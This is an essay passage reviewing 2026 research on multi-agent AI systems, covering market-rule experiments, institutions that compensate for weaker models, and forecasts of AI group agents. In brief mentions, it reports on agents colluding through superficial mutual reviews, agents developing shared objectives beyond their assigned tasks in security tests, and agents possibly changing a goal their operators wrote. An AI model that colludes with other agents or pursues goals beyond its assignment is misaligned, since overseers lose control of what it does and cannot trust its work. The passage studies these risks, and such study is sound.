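### The same agents under different rules

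If groups of agents had firm preferences of their own, those preferences should survive a change in the rules. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, ran small markets of four buyers and four sellers under five sets of rules, keeping the agents, their instructions about profit, and the values and costs of the goods the same. The best possible result was three trades with a total gain of 120.

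| Rules | Share of possible gain achieved | Buyers' share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone submits a sealed offer and a program matches them | 88.6% | Less than half |
| Agents arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 71.5% | Less than half |
| Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 14.3% |
| Random pairs make one proposal each | 56.4% | About half |

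Most of the gain goes to the side that doesn't post prices, whether that is the buyers or the sellers. The side that posts seems to make generous offers so that somebody will accept them. Someone who saw only the market in which sellers post prices might instead conclude that these agents favour buyers.

The rules also changed which model looked most capable. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible gain with sealed offers. When agents arrived in turn, it achieved 35%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81%. A score for a group of agents therefore depends partly on the group's rules. Chupilkin tested models from 2025 and ran only ten markets for each model under each set of rules, all with the same set of values and costs, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the differences.

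Good rules sometimes make up for weaker agents. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, split 16 clues to a puzzle among several agents. A program checked each agent's report against its clue and put the valid reports in a shared table. With this table, a group running a small model (8 billion parameters) was right 58 percentage points more often than a model nearly nine times as large without it. With the table but only some of the clues, the small model's accuracy fell to as little as 26%. The advantage depends on the rules supplying something the agents lack. Han found that the advantage shrinks if nobody can check the reports or if a stronger model can do the same work directly.

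Agents may also organise themselves in ways that the designers of their rules didn't intend. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes experiments on this, though the paper has no results yet. The experiments would give matched populations of research agents different rules and measure separately what each population achieves and whether it keeps to the aims people set. Under one possible rule, agents would earn the right to publish by reviewing others' papers. Törnberg warns that they might write superficial reviews or collude. A circle of agents that approve one another's papers would be a new organisation within the official one, with an effect the rule's designers didn't want.

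Törnberg's real example is OpenAI's security tests of July 2026, in which the agents developed shared objectives beyond their assigned tasks. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR has documented agents giving up their own chance of completing a task to benefit the group. One would expect this from members of a group agent, but it would also happen if each agent had learned in training to help whoever it works with. One could test the second explanation by placing a single agent among strangers with unrelated tasks.

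### Will AI systems form group agents?

*From AGI to ASI*, by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, forecasts that coordinated AI systems could become group agents, such as automated corporations, with beliefs and motives distinct from their members'. These groups would need human-level AI members and could solve problems that no single member could. The paper argues that specialising may make AI systems more efficient, that specialists have to coordinate, and that group agency "may easily emerge" from this.

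AI systems also have advantages over human staff. A human firm needs layers of managers because one person can talk to only a limited number of others, while an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Many employees could be copies of one agent, which would make it easier to give them a common aim.

The last step, from coordination to agency, is the weakest. Drivers on Pigou's two roads and traders in a market coordinate without the group having to represent a goal, and a large network of specialised AI services could do the same.

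The forecast is also less interesting when the members are copies, because List and Pettit's argument that a group has attitudes of its own depends on members who disagree. If every member is a copy with the same information and aims, the group's view is just the view each of them holds. Copies that have read different files can disagree, so the argument may still apply to them.

*From AGI to ASI* leaves open the question of how much more a group of similar language models can achieve together than separately. It notes that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, since it may amount to different prompts for the same model, and that the gains from using a group often come from working in parallel. The overhead of coordinating a group with fixed resources also grows with its size.

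Present-day agents are often poor at forming a group without a hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says they work well when they can treat one another as tools, but have trouble dealing with long-lived peers who have goals of their own. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), 25 agents shared a canvas and had instructions to do something together. Each drew an elaborate picture in its own square and explained it well, but the canvas as a whole made no sense. On Moltbook, most agents didn't reply to one another.

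These failures may not last, since the models are improving quickly, so they are more a reason to doubt when group agents will appear than whether they can. They also count mainly against group agents that form without anyone planning them. A company could build one deliberately much more easily, by writing down a goal, having software check the group's decisions for contradictions, and giving one agent the authority to act on them. The result would meet List's definition, and its goal would be the one the company wrote down, unless the agents later changed it.
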